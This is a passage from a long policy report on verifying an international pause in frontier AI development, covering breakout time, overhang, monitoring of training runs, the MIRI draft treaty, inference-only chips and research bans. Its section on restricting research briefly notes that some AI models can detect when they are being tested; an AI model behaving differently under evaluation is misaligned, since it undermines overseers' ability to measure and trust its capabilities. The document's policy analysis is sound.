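Iran's breakout time, the time it would need to make enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb, depended on how much uranium it had already enriched and how fast its centrifuges could enrich more. The 2015 nuclear deal limited both its stockpile and its centrifuges. The United States withdrew from the deal in 2018, and Iran's breakout time later fell to weeks.

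For AI, the most capable permitted model would correspond to the enriched uranium, and chips and training methods would correspond to the centrifuges. Governments could allow a stronger model with fewer chips or a weaker one with more, as long as anyone who cheated would need the same time to reach a dangerous level. If a better training method leaked, they could restore that time by permitting fewer chips or ordering a model deleted. One version of the idea aims for two to three years, in the hope that the actual time, which nobody can measure well, would be at least one year.

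Deleting secret models would have a limited effect because a cheat could start from openly released ones. If the best open models are six to eight months behind the frontier, deleting every more capable secret model would set the cheat back by at most six to eight months.

The calculation is also much less certain than for uranium. An AI model can help develop its successor, whereas enriched uranium doesn't help a country run its centrifuges, so the last part of the work may go fastest. In Gan's model, the first half of the distance takes 15 months at full speed and the second half takes three. A pause at the halfway point would look cautious but leave very little time. Experts also disagree about which abilities are dangerous and how far away they are, so two governments could calculate very different breakout times from the same facts.

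Breakout time is therefore more useful for setting limits than as a limit itself. A developer can't check whether its next run would shorten the world's breakout time from 26 months to 23, but it can count FLOP and chips. The Iran deal similarly set Iran's limits in kilograms of uranium and numbers of centrifuges, which were calculated from a breakout time of one year.

### Does a pause store up a jump?

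Critics of a pause often argue that it would only postpone progress and then release it all at once. Researchers call the stored-up potential an overhang. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang*, written when GPT-4 was the leading model, gives two conditions for such a jump. The restriction must end suddenly or someone must evade it, and developers must be able to catch up to where they would have been without the pause. If progress resumes at its old rate, a two-year pause delays everything by two years without causing a jump.

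AI Impacts expects that companies would partly catch up after a pause. A company would do better at a run of 10^28 FLOP if it had done one of 10^27 a year earlier, and a paused company would have missed that practice. It would also have missed the revenue and research tools that better models bring. But a pause could plausibly end suddenly if the rule expired, a court struck it down, or a government became alarmed by a rival's progress. A limit that rises gradually would avoid a sudden expiry.

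The danger may be greater if AI systems can do most of the research by the time the pause begins. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* examines Plan A, a proposal by the AI Futures Project for a deal between the United States and China. The deal would hold back software from about 2030 while the two countries kept building chips. The world's computing capacity would grow about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase would make a runaway acceleration of AI research about five times faster. If the deal collapsed, the acceleration would therefore be

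in 2033: 5² = 25 times faster

in 2040: 5⁴ ≈ 600 times faster

Work that would have taken a year would take two weeks in 2033 and a day or less in 2040. These numbers depend heavily on the factor of five. In Gan's model, a tenfold increase in chips speeds up research only about 3.2 times, so the same growth would make research 10 times faster in 2033 and 100 times faster in 2040. Even then, a year's work would take less than four days in 2040.

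Plan A also lets companies research and publish new methods while an international body decides which are too dangerous to use. Anyone who cheated could adopt all the banned methods at once.

The plan would make the growth in chips reversible. *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending* describes putting new American data centres in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada, where the other side could destroy them without starting a war. Rivals could also hold switches that turn off each other's chips. Forethought doubts that a government would use such measures. If China destroyed American data centres after a breach, it would expect to lose its own, and a few days of hesitation might be enough for the side that cheated to win.

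Governments could instead limit the growth in chips from the beginning, and Forethought leans towards that option while software improves slowly. They could build more chips later, but would find it very hard to destroy valuable ones. Limiting chips has drawbacks. New methods leak to secret projects more easily than hardware does. Extra computing capacity might also make AI safer, for example by letting developers use large models that reason in readable text. And when lawful projects have few chips, a hidden site with 100,000 chips has a larger share of the total computing power.

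A jump also depends partly on how developers choose to use their computing capacity. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, a companion paper about a single laboratory, Gan (2026) calculates that a laboratory starting a year late can repeat its original path with an eighth of its capacity instead of half, because its capacity quadruples during that year. It could give the rest to safety research or to customers. A regulator could insist on this after an orderly end to a pause, but not after a collapse, when every developer would fear that the others were using all their capacity to advance.

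The same paper finds that catching up quickly could reduce the danger. If safety research achieves nothing and a laboratory pauses for a year at the start, it later passes through the more dangerous levels faster. Because it spends less time at each, the probability of catastrophe falls by 4.7 percentage points from 75 percent. A pause that begins after month 12.8 raises the risk, because the laboratory spends the year operating a more dangerous model. But Gan assumes that the danger of moving to a stronger model depends on the size of the step, not its speed. Critics who worry about a jump believe the opposite, so the calculation can't settle whether they are right.

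*Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* accepts that an ineffective pause could leave the world worse off, with more chips and less political will for a second attempt, but still rates a simple slowdown as probably better than nothing. The objection applies most strongly to a ban on large training runs alone, because it would hold back new models while the chips that could train them kept accumulating.

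## Checking compliance with a ban on training runs

If AI chips keep running under a ban on training runs, inspectors have to check what they are used for, even if governments have declared every large data centre. For example, the owner of a site with 100,000 chips might say that they are used to answer customers' questions. Inspectors would have to establish that the chips aren't also being used to train a banned model, preferably without learning the owner's secrets.

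The owner could cheat by describing a forbidden run as something else, leaving it out of the records, or describing it truthfully and hoping nobody notices that it breaks the rules. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Mauricio Baker and colleagues treat each of these as a separate problem and point out that a cheat will choose the method least likely to be caught. If inspectors would expose 95 percent of false descriptions but only 40 percent of omissions, a cheat would omit the run, and inspectors would have a 40 percent chance of catching it.

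### Accounting for the chips' time

Inspectors can begin with what a site could have computed and subtract the work that they have confirmed as permitted:

unexplained work = n × r × u × t − confirmed work

The first four terms are the number of chips, their peak speed, the fraction of that speed they reach, and how long they run. If the unexplained computation is smaller than the limit on a training run, the site cannot have broken the limit on its own.

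At a large site, an inspection accurate enough to enforce a high limit on training runs may be useless for enforcing a low one. If inspectors fail to account for 5 percent of the 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP that 100,000 H100s can perform in a day, the owner could use 1.7 × 10^23 FLOP a day undetected. At that rate, a run of 10^24 FLOP, the limit in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, would take six days. A run of 10^27 FLOP, the limit in two other proposals, would take 16 years.

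Baker and colleagues conclude that governments could eventually verify rules on AI in six largely independent ways, but only for work that occupies thousands of chips for several months. Their conclusion doesn't extend to the draft treaty's limit, because even 5,000 chips working for three months perform about 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP, 16 times that limit.

### Repeating parts of a declared run

The computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to confirm declared training in a 2023 paper, *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, named after a language model from the company DeepMind. In outline, it works like this:

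1. The developer records the code, the data and the order in which the model sees the data, and saves checkpoints during the run.
2. Software built into the chips occasionally takes a snapshot of the weights in their memory.
3. Inspectors choose some chips, retrieve the snapshots and ask the developer to show which training run produced them.
4. The inspectors start from one of the saved checkpoints, repeat the training up to the next one, and see whether they arrive at the same weights.

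Repeating a small sample is enough. If a share f of the segments between checkpoints is false and inspectors repeat s of them at random, they find at least one false segment with probability

1 − (1 − f)^s

If 1 percent of a training run's segments are false, repeating 100 randomly chosen segments gives a 63 percent chance of finding at least one false segment, and repeating 300 gives a 95 percent chance. For a run with 10,000 segments, repeating 300 takes 3 percent of the original computation. Under a limit of 10^24 FLOP, that is at most 3 × 10^22 FLOP, which 100 chips can do in about nine days.

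The comparison in the last step can only be approximate, because chips round their results, and adding the same numbers in a different order gives slightly different totals. Inspectors therefore have to allow for some difference, and a cheat can try to stay within it. A cheat might also construct checkpoints that pass the test without having done the training. Researchers have devised further tests against such forgeries, but Baker and colleagues still list the problem as unsolved. They would also use the method to check the answers a model gives to customers, by having inspectors regenerate a sample with the declared model. The owner would then have to store its customers' questions, some of them private.

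Inspectors also need a place where they can repeat the work without either side being able to cheat. Baker and colleagues suggest a small "trusted cluster" of computers that the inspectors would supply and operate. The owner's side would control the room around them, block radio signals, search people for storage devices as they leave, and let out only a short result, such as whether the declaration was true.

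Repeating declared work cannot expose a run that the owner left out of its records. Shavit's snapshots could expose such a run, but only if the chips' own software is trustworthy. Inspectors who don't trust the software can measure the chips from outside.

### Power and network traffic

Training and serving customers put different loads on a chip. During training, a group of chips repeats the same cycle of calculation and communication thousands of times, while the load from customers rises and falls with demand. A meter on the power supply can detect these patterns without recording any code or data.

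An owner who knows about the meter can disguise the pattern. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart give the example of slowing training by 20 percent to make it look like inference. A run of Grok 4's size on 100,000 chips would then take just under six months instead of five, a delay that would do little to deter a government. They think verification and enforcement should make cheating many times harder, for instance by making a forbidden run take more than 100 times as long. At 100 times as long, the same run would take 40 years. They add that weaker measures can still help, especially in combination.

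The meter is more useful if inspectors can briefly read the code. They confirm that the chips are serving customers with a particular model and record how much power this work draws. After that, they need only check that new readings stay close to the recorded ones.

Researchers have begun to test whether such measurements can detect deliberate deception. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) uses readings of the current that an Nvidia H200 chip drew during training, inference and work unrelated to AI. In some of the readings, the researchers hid periods of training inside work they declared as inference. This is the right kind of test, but a data centre has tens of thousands of chips, and its owner would have much more time to work out how to hide training.

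Network traffic reveals more than power use does, because it contains the data that chips exchange. Inspectors could attach devices to the cables, record a random sample, and compare it with the traffic the declared work should produce. Baker and colleagues warn that a device able to see all the traffic between chips would require changes to some of the most advanced hardware in the data centre. The traffic also has to be unencrypted, or the owner has to hand over the key.

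Another difficulty is that the recording device needs a processor, and each side may suspect the other of tampering with it. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a way to record a cluster's inputs and outputs without a processor that both sides trust. A fingerprint is a short code calculated from a much longer piece of data, and changing the data would change the code. If inspectors hold fingerprints of everything that went in and out of a cluster, the owner can't later pass off different data as the original, though the method doesn't determine whether the work was allowed.

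Inspectors could also restrict the traffic instead of analysing it. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing a data centre into pods of perhaps 128 chips, with fast connections inside each pod and very slow ones to the outside. Text takes up little space. Suppose that a pod writes 100,000 tokens a second, at 32 bits each. It needs a connection of

10^5 × 32 = 3.2 × 10^6 bits per second

Pods that train a model together also have to exchange adjustments to its weights. For the earlier example of a model with 10^11 weights, sending one adjustment takes

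1.6 × 10^12 / (3.2 × 10^6) = 5 × 10^5 seconds

or almost six days, and training needs many thousands of adjustments. Even with a connection ten times as fast, each would take 14 hours. Scher and Thiergart consider this one of the most effective methods if governments need something soon, because it uses existing technology and doesn't require access to code. Inspectors and cameras would make sure that nobody changed the cables.

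A single pod can still train a model by itself. At 40 percent utilisation, 128 H100s reach 10^24 FLOP in seven and a half months, though they would need about 310 years for a run of Grok 4's size. Pods of this size therefore suit a high compute limit, but the draft treaty's lower limit would require smaller pods or additional checks. The pods' slow connections would also hinder permitted services that produce images or video. They would not stop a pod from generating practice answers for a reinforcement learning run elsewhere, because those answers are only text, which slow connections can carry.

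### Records made by the chips

A chip could in principle record its own work. It would need secure boot, a feature that lets it start only with approved basic software. That software could then use a secret key stored in the chip to sign a record of the model and data in use. A stricter version would block forbidden work, or would stop working unless an authority regularly renewed its licence.

Having chips sign records of their own work would give inspectors the clearest view of what each chip has done, and some of the necessary features are already on the market. But the owner has physical access to the chip and could spend years trying to break its security. A government that extracted the chip's secret key could sign false records. Intel counted 55 security flaws found in 2024 in its own and AMD's technologies of this kind. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security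 module that had a high official rating. Many flaws are in the hardware, so a software update can't fix them. Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

The country that checks the records may also distrust the company that made the chips. American and Chinese inspectors might each suspect that the other country's chips contain a hidden way to evade the rules.

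Scher and Thiergart would therefore start with a separate security processor, placed next to the AI chip inside a sealed box that destroys the chip if anyone tampers with it. The processor could be much simpler than an AI chip, and technicians could add it to chips already in use. They estimated one to two years for development and another for production and installation.

### Inspectors, cameras and insiders

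The oldest methods rely on human inspectors, who can visit a data centre, compare serial numbers with a register, and look for missing chips or undeclared cables. Cameras can record the racks between visits. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that civilian nuclear plants don't supply weapons programmes, uses more than 1,400 cameras, 400 radiation and other sensors, and 23,000 seals for similar monitoring. But inspectors can't tell what chips are calculating by looking at them, so visits mainly protect the other methods from tampering.

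Employees can see much more. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, Meta listed 529 to Llama 3, and Google DeepMind listed 1,254 to its first Gemini models. Baker and colleagues suggest giving staff regular private meetings with inspectors and paying rewards for reports of violations. Inspectors could also interview employees and check their accounts for contradictions, and intelligence agencies could look for their own sources. As with hidden sites, though, a government could rely on a few loyal people, and it may need even fewer as AI takes over more of the engineering.

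### What is ready in 2026

Methods that rely on people could start soon after an agreement. Most of the technical ones still need development or testing:

| Method | What exists | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors, cameras and seals | Routine use at nuclear sites | Permission to enter data centres |
| Whistleblowers, interviews and spies | Long use in other fields | Evidence that they would expose a small, loyal group |
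| Slow connections between pods | Suitable network equipment | Tests against determined evasion |
| Repeating parts of a run | Research protocols | Trusted clusters and reliable tests for forgeries |
| Power measurement | Laboratory experiments | Sensors and analysis for whole data centres |
| Network taps | Research designs | Devices that can see all traffic between chips |
| Records made by chips | Security features on current chips | Protection against a government that owns the chips |

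The proposals for checking compliance reflect this difference. Of the eight that Koopmanschap and Barten compared, seven rely on on-site inspectors, four use devices on or near the chips, and three would check declared computing work by repeating it.

In March 2026 MIRI's *Summary* of the work by Scher and Thiergart still described current chip security as inadequate against a well-resourced attacker. Research on chip security has received little money. Baker and colleagues identified $4.1 million in grants for one leading type of security device in 2024, less than the price of 140 H100s, with $2 million to $10 million expected for this and related hardware in 2025.

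Export controls may produce working verification methods sooner than a treaty does. The United States restricts sales of advanced chips and wants to know where they end up. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) examines checks that could be in place within about a year to establish where the chips are, who has access to them, and whether anyone uses them for a prohibited purpose. The US government, exporters or independent auditors could carry out these checks, which could later help to monitor an international agreement. But an exporter can refuse to sell to a customer who won't cooperate, and the parties to a treaty don't have that power over each other's existing chips.

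### The MIRI draft treaty

The draft treaty that Scher and colleagues published in November 2025 is the fullest attempt to combine these methods. It would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, require approval and monitoring for those above 10^22 FLOP, and limit further training of models that existed before the treaty took effect to 10^23 FLOP.

Each country has 120 days to move all clusters above 16 H100-equivalents into declared sites, or declare the sites where they already are. It must then update its register every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving chips. Owners keep their chips and can still use them for permitted work.

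Before starting a run between the two thresholds, the developer must report all its code and data and estimate the total FLOP. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must then both approve the run in writing. They check that the code uses only methods on an approved list. Staff of the treaty's technical body can ask for checkpoints during the run and order a halt if the model shows worrying abilities.

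The United States and China would also form the treaty's first executive council, where each would have a veto. A university in Paris could therefore need approval from both countries for a training run that 16 chips can finish in one to three weeks. Scher and colleagues defend this arrangement by arguing that the two countries are the centres of frontier AI and won't trust anyone else's inspections. Other states could join the council later, but they might reasonably object in the meantime.

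For chips in daily use, the draft allows every method described above and leaves the choice to the technical body. If none gives enough assurance at a particular site, the owner must switch the chips off and let inspectors confirm that they stay off. This rule puts the burden of proof on the owner of a declared data centre, whereas under the nuclear test ban doubtful evidence tends to protect the accused, as it did China in the dispute over Lop Nor. However, a government could abuse the rule by claiming to be unconvinced about a rival's most valuable site.

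The draft also allows lighter inspections at sensitive sites, such as military and intelligence facilities, with more automatic monitoring and fewer foreign visitors. Governments might refuse to sign without this exception, but a government that wanted to cheat would probably do so at one of these sites.

Scher and colleagues admit that the political will for these measures doesn't exist, and they propose introducing them in stages. Governments would begin by building confidence and sharing information, then move towards the full treaty as their concern about AI grew. They could also register chips in stages, for example by declaring sites with more than 100,000 H100-equivalents in the first ten days and those with more than 10,000 in the next 30. This would give inspectors time to build up their capacity, but it would also give anyone who wanted to hide chips time to move them.

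### Permitted and forbidden work on one machine

A nuclear explosion has no everyday civilian use that could disguise it, so an inspector who finds fresh radioactive debris from one has found a violation. But by the time an inspector visits a data centre after a forbidden training run, the chips may be serving customers again and the checkpoint may be on a disk in another city.

The political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe use two measures to explain why some technologies are harder to control than others. The first is how easily an outsider can distinguish military uses from civilian ones. When this is difficult, inspectors have to look more closely. The second is how deeply the technology is integrated into the civilian economy and the rest of a country's armed forces. When it is deeply integrated, a close inspection also reveals a lot that has nothing to do with the agreement.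 Missile silos are easier to control by both measures, because they are easy to recognise and are not part of ordinary industry. Biotechnology is harder to control, because a fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons, and the factory around it may be full of trade secrets.

An AI data centre is as easy to spot as a missile silo, but its uses are as hard to tell apart as a fermenter's. Its civilian and military uses are also highly integrated, since one cloud company may rent chips in the same building to a bank, a hospital and a defence ministry.

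Vaynman and her colleague Andrew Coe had earlier used the cost of inspection to explain why arms control is so rare. A state needs enough access to see whether its rival is complying, but the same access can reveal weaknesses that the rival could exploit in a war. In simplified form, an agreement is possible only if

access needed to detect cheating ≤ access the other side can safely give

For some weapons, no level of access satisfies both sides, even if they would both prefer a world without those weapons.

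Better technology lets inspectors learn more from less access, but it also lets them learn more of what they aren't supposed to know, according to an August 2026 article in War on the Rocks. The article considers an agreement under which the United States and China declare all training runs above a certain size. Even summary reports of chip use could show how often a laboratory runs experiments, and records of breakdowns could show how reliable a country's computing is. A rival could combine these reports with satellite images, job advertisements and scientific papers, and store them until it had better AI to analyse them. Improved analysis therefore reduces the access inspectors need, but it may also reduce the access a country can safely allow.

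The usual reply is that inspectors don't have to see the secrets. In a trusted cluster, a computer can examine the code and data and release only a yes or a no. Each answer is a single bit, whereas a model with 10^12 weights takes up 16 trillion bits, so nobody could steal the model through the answers. Some chips also have a feature called confidential computing, which keeps data encrypted except inside a program that both sides have approved. The UK's AI Security Institute has used it in a pilot with Anthropic to run safety tests without exposing either side's material. The partners wanted the pilot to succeed, however, so it is weak evidence of how well the technology would withstand an attack by a hostile government.

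This reply addresses the theft of models and code well. It addresses the concern in War on the Rocks less well, because the number and timing of the answers can reveal information even if each answer is a single bit. Inspectors could collect the answers and issue one report a month, which would hide much of the pattern but could also delay a warning by weeks. The article calls for "filterability", meaning that the inspected side should be able to confirm what the inspectors collected and kept, but it considers this unproven against a hostile state.

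Checking a ban may require countries to reveal fewer secrets than checking an agreement that only requires them to declare their runs. The runs developers would declare under the draft treaty would be far smaller than today's frontier runs and limited to approved methods, so their code should contain little worth stealing. Inspectors would still work in buildings that serve companies and ministries, but they would only have to establish that no large training run was happening there. It would be much harder to check that an existing model isn't helping with forbidden research, because inspectors would need to know what people were asking it.

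Engineers could also make training easier to distinguish from inference. MIRI favours chips that can run a finished model but cannot train one. Several companies already sell chips specialised for inference, which would probably be inefficient at pretraining. A determined government might pretrain models on them anyway, so the designers would have to block training deliberately. The millions of general-purpose chips already in data centres would still need inspection until their owners replaced them.

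## Stopping chips, research or investment instead of runs

Because the same chip can both train a model and run one, inspectors have to work out what it is computing. Instead of stopping training runs, a pause could stop the production of such chips, the research that makes training cheaper, or the funding for both. None of these would halt a training run already under way, but each could make later ones harder.

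### The hardwired pause

In early October 2026, more than two dozen researchers from Berkeley, Stanford, Oxford and elsewhere published a working paper on what they call a "hardwired pause". Wesley Holliday, one of them, told Nautilus that it would stop frontier training for perhaps ten years. Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday, in *Cómo podría funcionar una pausa en el desarrollo de la IA*, the Spanish version of their article in Mint, describe three steps:

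1. Factories stop making chips that can train frontier models.
2. They make inference-only chips instead, which run approved models but are of no practical use for training.
3. As the new chips become plentiful, owners retire the old ones.

Until the last step is complete, the plan has all the difficulties of checking a ban on training runs.

Running a model takes one pass through its weights for each token. Training adds a second pass in the opposite direction to calculate how much each weight contributed to the error, and then changes the weights. To train, a chip has to store the intermediate results of the first pass and exchange adjustments with thousands of other chips. Designers can leave out or restrict these abilities. But the second pass consists largely of multiplications, which a chip designed only to run models also performs, so a skilled engineer might get a loosely restricted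 chip to train slowly.

The strictest design makes the weights part of the chip. AI Central's *Hardwired* describes the HC1, a chip from the Toronto company Taalas. Its transistors permanently encode Llama 3.1 8B, a Meta model with eight billion weights. Nobody can train the model further on the HC1 because the weights are fixed. Taalas claims the chip generates about 17,000 tokens a second for each user, 74 times as many as an Nvidia H200, but no independent tests have been published. At the same density, a model with a trillion weights would need 125 such chips.

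Even the HC1 has some ordinary memory, which can hold adapters, small sets of extra weights that change how the model behaves. Developers could train adapters on other hardware and load them onto the chip, so a strict rule would have to cover adapters too.

A chip that runs only one model loses its value when a better model comes out. Eichengreen and his co-authors expect a pause on new frontier models to remove much of this drawback.

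Most inference hardware on sale is much less specialised. AI Central's *Tools For The Job* explains that in inference a chip first reads the whole prompt, performing thousands of calculations at once, and then writes the answer one token at a time. Nvidia bought the chip company Groq's inference unit for $20 billion in December 2025 and now combines Groq's chips, which write the answers, with its own general-purpose chips, which read the prompts. AMD and Cerebras divide the work in a similar way. These systems therefore contain chips that can train. To replace those chips, manufacturers would need one that reads prompts quickly but trains badly, which is harder to design because reading prompts and training both involve many calculations at once.

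### Where governments could stop the chips

The argument for targeting chips is that few companies can make them. ASML's most advanced lithography machines each travel in containers spread over 20 trucks and three cargo planes, and depend on mirrors from a single German company, Zeiss. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of the industry's supply chain, gives figures for other steps, some of them based on research from 2021:

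| Step | Concentration |
|---|---|
| Chip design software | Three firms have 74 percent of the market |
| High-bandwidth memory | Three firms: SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron |
| Most advanced processor manufacturing | 92 percent in Taiwan |
| AI chips | One firm supplies about 86 percent |

The effect of a halt in chip production on other industries depends on which manufacturing step is stopped. *Measured from the feed* (2026), a study of AI video, cites an estimate that in 2025 the four largest AI chip designers used about 90 percent of the world's high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging, which joins the processor to its memory, but only about 12 percent of the most advanced processor production. Halting all of that processor production would also affect phone and laptop makers, while halting the memory and packaging would affect little besides AI.

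The HC1 needs neither high-bandwidth memory nor advanced packaging, so factories could keep making chips like it during such a halt. But the rule would also miss some chips that can train models. Cerebras puts 44 gigabytes of memory directly on a processor the size of a dinner plate, and customers can use the processor for training as well as inference. Governments would therefore have to examine chip designs too. Scher suggests inspectors could take finished chips apart and work with the manufacturers, which see the designs.

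A breach at a known factory would be fairly easy to detect. According to *The Closing Window*, tracking new production is considerably easier than finding chips already sold. A pause in chip production would also take longer to undo than a halt in training. A factory needs months to turn a blank silicon wafer into finished advanced chips, and a new fleet of chips needs a building to house it, whereas a developer that already has chips can resume training from a checkpoint at once.

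### Whether it could last ten years

Eichengreen and his co-authors claim that a pause could last a decade or more, depending partly on how fast training becomes more efficient. Will Fithian, a statistician and one of the three, told Nautilus that training GPT-6 Astra probably took four to six months on more than 100,000 chips. The table shows how many of the same chips someone would need to repeat that run in the same time as methods improve:

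| Yearly gain from better methods | After 5 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| 1.2 times | 40,000 | 16,000 |
| 1.5 times | 13,000 | 1,700 |
| 3 times | 400 | 2 |

Outsiders cannot reliably find hidden sites of about 10,000 chips, by Koopmanschap and Barten's estimate. If the run is to need more than that at the end of a decade, the yearly gain g has to satisfy

100,000 / g^10 > 10,000, so g < 1.26

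or less than 26 percent a year. The usual estimate for recent years is a threefold gain. Repeating Astra would only match a model that already exists, though, and a cheat would presumably want a better one. If the dangerous run is ten times as large, the limit on g rises to about 1.58. That is still far below the recent rate, so a ten-year pause on chips also needs research to slow down a great deal.

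The old chips could undermine the plan too. Mint acknowledges that the pause might fail without a sufficiently thorough census of them. Fithian is optimistic about one, because companies record expensive equipment when they buy it and again when they deduct its cost from their taxes. These records should work well for ordinary businesses, but not for smugglers or for governments, which don't need a tax deduction. Retiring the known chips will also take time. Cloud companies commonly expect a server to last five or six years, and owners who had to give theirs up sooner would want compensation.

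National chip industries are a slower threat. China has long tried to build its own complete supply chain, and Fithian says it can make the second-best type of lithography machine but still needs foreign components. Chinese manufacturers already produce AI chips without ASML's best machines, in smaller numbers and at greater cost. The plan assumes that China and the United States both want to pause if each can verify the other. If one of them refused, Fithian thinks other countries could slow it down a lot, though he concedes it might eventually build the whole supply chain itself. A ten-year pause would give it a reason to try and the time to do so.

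There would be economic costs even if everybody complied. Companies have planned data centres on the assumption that better models will help pay for them. Scientists also use chips that can train AI models, so one proposal is to create international "scientific preserves" where researchers could run declared, transparent projects. The companies with today's best models could become protected monopolies, since nobody could train a competing model.

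### Restricting research

Scher's study, published in June 2026, starts from the problem in the table. AI progress depends on computation, data and algorithms, so a rule that controls only computation still allows progress through the other two. He asks how governments could check a ban on research into better methods, but deliberately doesn't say which research they should ban. That omission makes the ban look easier to check than it would be, because inspectors can't search for forbidden research until somebody has defined it.

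He considers three kinds of violator. A government might run a secret project with excellent security and its own hidden data centre. An established company such as OpenAI or DeepSeek would be highly skilled but generally law-abiding, and the authorities would know where to find it. Academics and others with few resources, perhaps acting on principle, would probably advance slowly unless they discovered a new approach to AI.

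Inspectors can demand records from a known company, but they first have to find the others. Scher therefore sorts his 28 possible measures by target:

| Target | Measures | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Secret projects | 8 | Whistleblowers, intelligence gathering, international search warrants, sting operations |
| Declared organisations | 12 | Automated review of code, resident auditors, approval of research plans |
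| Declared chips | 5 | Review of training code, monitoring of inference |
| Spread of models and methods | 3 | Better security for algorithms and for models able to do AI research |

Five of the 28 are not verification in the usual sense. One would have leaders announce publicly that secret AI research is a serious offence, even if a superior orders it.

Scher expects whistleblowers and intelligence agencies to be the best means of finding secret projects. He cites the US Securities and Exchange Commission as a model for rewards. It gives whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. A secret government project would not pay a fine, so the parties to a treaty would have to fund the rewards themselves. They might also have to offer asylum to whistleblowers' families.

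The review of training code has the narrower purpose of stopping new methods from being used on most of the world's chips. Suppose a secret group discovers a better method on a few dozen hidden chips. To build a large model with it, the group would want to use a large data centre, which governments would probably be monitoring. Inspectors there would compare the training code with methods known before the ban and question anything new. They could not prevent the discovery, and the check would fail if the group had enough hidden chips for the full run.

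Inspectors could also test models for unexplained improvement. If computation and methods are both frozen, new models shouldn't get much better, so a large improvement would be suspicious. Scher treats such an improvement only as a reason to investigate, because nobody can reliably predict how capable a model will be and some models can detect when they are being tested.

He favours software that scans declared organisations' code and reports only possible violations. This would be difficult because violations would be rare. Suppose the software examines a million code changes a month, ten of which belong to forbidden research. If it finds nine of the ten and wrongly flags one harmless change in a thousand, inspectors get about 1,000 false alarms and nine real ones. They would have to read a lot of lawful code, and the companies would lose much of the privacy that automation was supposed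 to protect.

### How much research would stop

Research has few of the features that make a nuclear test easy to ban. Barnett's study of small experiments found that a group can test many ideas on a handful of chips. A group can also divide the work among people who never meet, and inspectors cannot make them forget a method that works. Researchers who move to permitted AI work could quickly return to the banned research if the ban ended.

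But a ban could discourage people even if inspectors missed most breaches. Scher expects prison sentences, social stigma and the loss of investors to cut total effort in frontier research to about 1 to 10 percent of its previous level. He calls this an informal and speculative guess.

It would make a large difference to a chip pause. If the gain from better methods fell in proportion to effort, 10 percent of the effort would turn a threefold yearly gain into

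3^0.1 ≈ 1.12

or 12 percent a year. Repeating Astra's training would then still take about 33,000 chips after ten years, instead of two. Proportionality is probably too optimistic, though. Researchers often duplicate each other's work, so losing nine in ten of them need not cost nine-tenths of the progress, and the people who continued might include a government's best scientists.

Automating AI research could weaken the ban further. Scher thinks tens of thousands of people is a reasonable estimate of how many have the relevant skills, few enough for intelligence agencies to notice when several of the best disappear from view. A project that uses AI systems as researchers needs only chips and the weights of a capable model. It can run as many copies of the model as its chips allow, and it employs fewer people who might reveal it.

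Governments might object less to close surveillance of AI systems than to close surveillance of human researchers. Scher suggests using software to scan the questions users ask a model, and its answers, for forbidden research. The software would still expose what users ask, and they might disguise their research as something permitted. It would also work only on chips that inspectors know about.

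Another option is to keep models from becoming good at AI research. Scher gives the example of limiting computer code to 5 percent of the training data and requiring a low score on tests of AI research. That would sacrifice one of the most useful things models do. It would also come too late for models that already help develop their successors, unless their owners deleted them or locked them away.

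### Privacy and open science

Under some of Scher's measures, high-risk researchers might have to work on monitored computers in secure rooms without their phones. Organisations would submit research plans before starting and papers before publishing. Scher also lists polygraphs, although he notes that scientists have not established that they are reliable for screening. He warns that governments could use such powers for political repression or to suppress legitimate research.

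The US Atomic Energy Act is a precedent for reviewing papers before publication. It makes information about nuclear weapon design secret from the moment anyone creates it. In 1979 the government used the act to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works, but dropped the case after a newspaper published similar information. Computer scientists share far more of their work than bomb designers do, often while it is still in progress, so reviewing their papers before publication would disrupt many more people.

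AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* proposes a simpler method called "Whole-Lab Inspection". American and Chinese inspectors would work inside frontier companies, with broad physical access and permission to read internal messages and work logs. Inspections could start without years of technical development. But each country would have to show a rival's inspectors nearly everything its leading companies were doing, and inspecting a company such as OpenAI would not reveal what a secret government laboratory was doing.

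### Who pays for frontier AI

Research grants pay for little of this work. After their first-quarter results, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta together planned about $725 billion of capital spending in 2026, much of it on data centres and chips. That is roughly 20 times what the NIH awarded in grants in the year to September 2024.

AI developers also sign multi-year contracts for other companies' computing capacity. *Who Can Say No?* (2026), a paper on control of the AI companies, cites an estimate by The Information that Anthropic made agreements worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026. It pays for computing with money from customers and investors, and its investors include Amazon and Google, which also sell it computing. Its stock-market listing would add many new shareholders.

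No single funder of AI has the position that NIH holds in pathogen research. If one of the four big companies stopped spending, the other three would continue and could rent capacity to its former customers, and they would have a commercial reason to do so.

An investment pause would limit how fast developers add chips, but it would be slow to affect training because they could keep using the chips they already have. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), a study of national AI capability, reports that on one trend a single large frontier run will cost more than $1 billion by 2027. This figure counts energy and the share of the hardware's value that the run uses up. A new one-gigawatt data centre costs nearly $40 billion. If the four companies cut their spending by 99 percent, they would still have more than $7 billion a year, enough for several such runs on chips that they already own.

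A government could still prohibit certain payments. Since January 2025, US rules have barred Americans from some investments in Chinese companies that develop AI systems trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. Banks and accountants can check compliance with such a rule, but it restricts only the investor, so a company can pay for training out of its own revenue or turn to investors in countries without the rule.

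### A halt to data-centre construction

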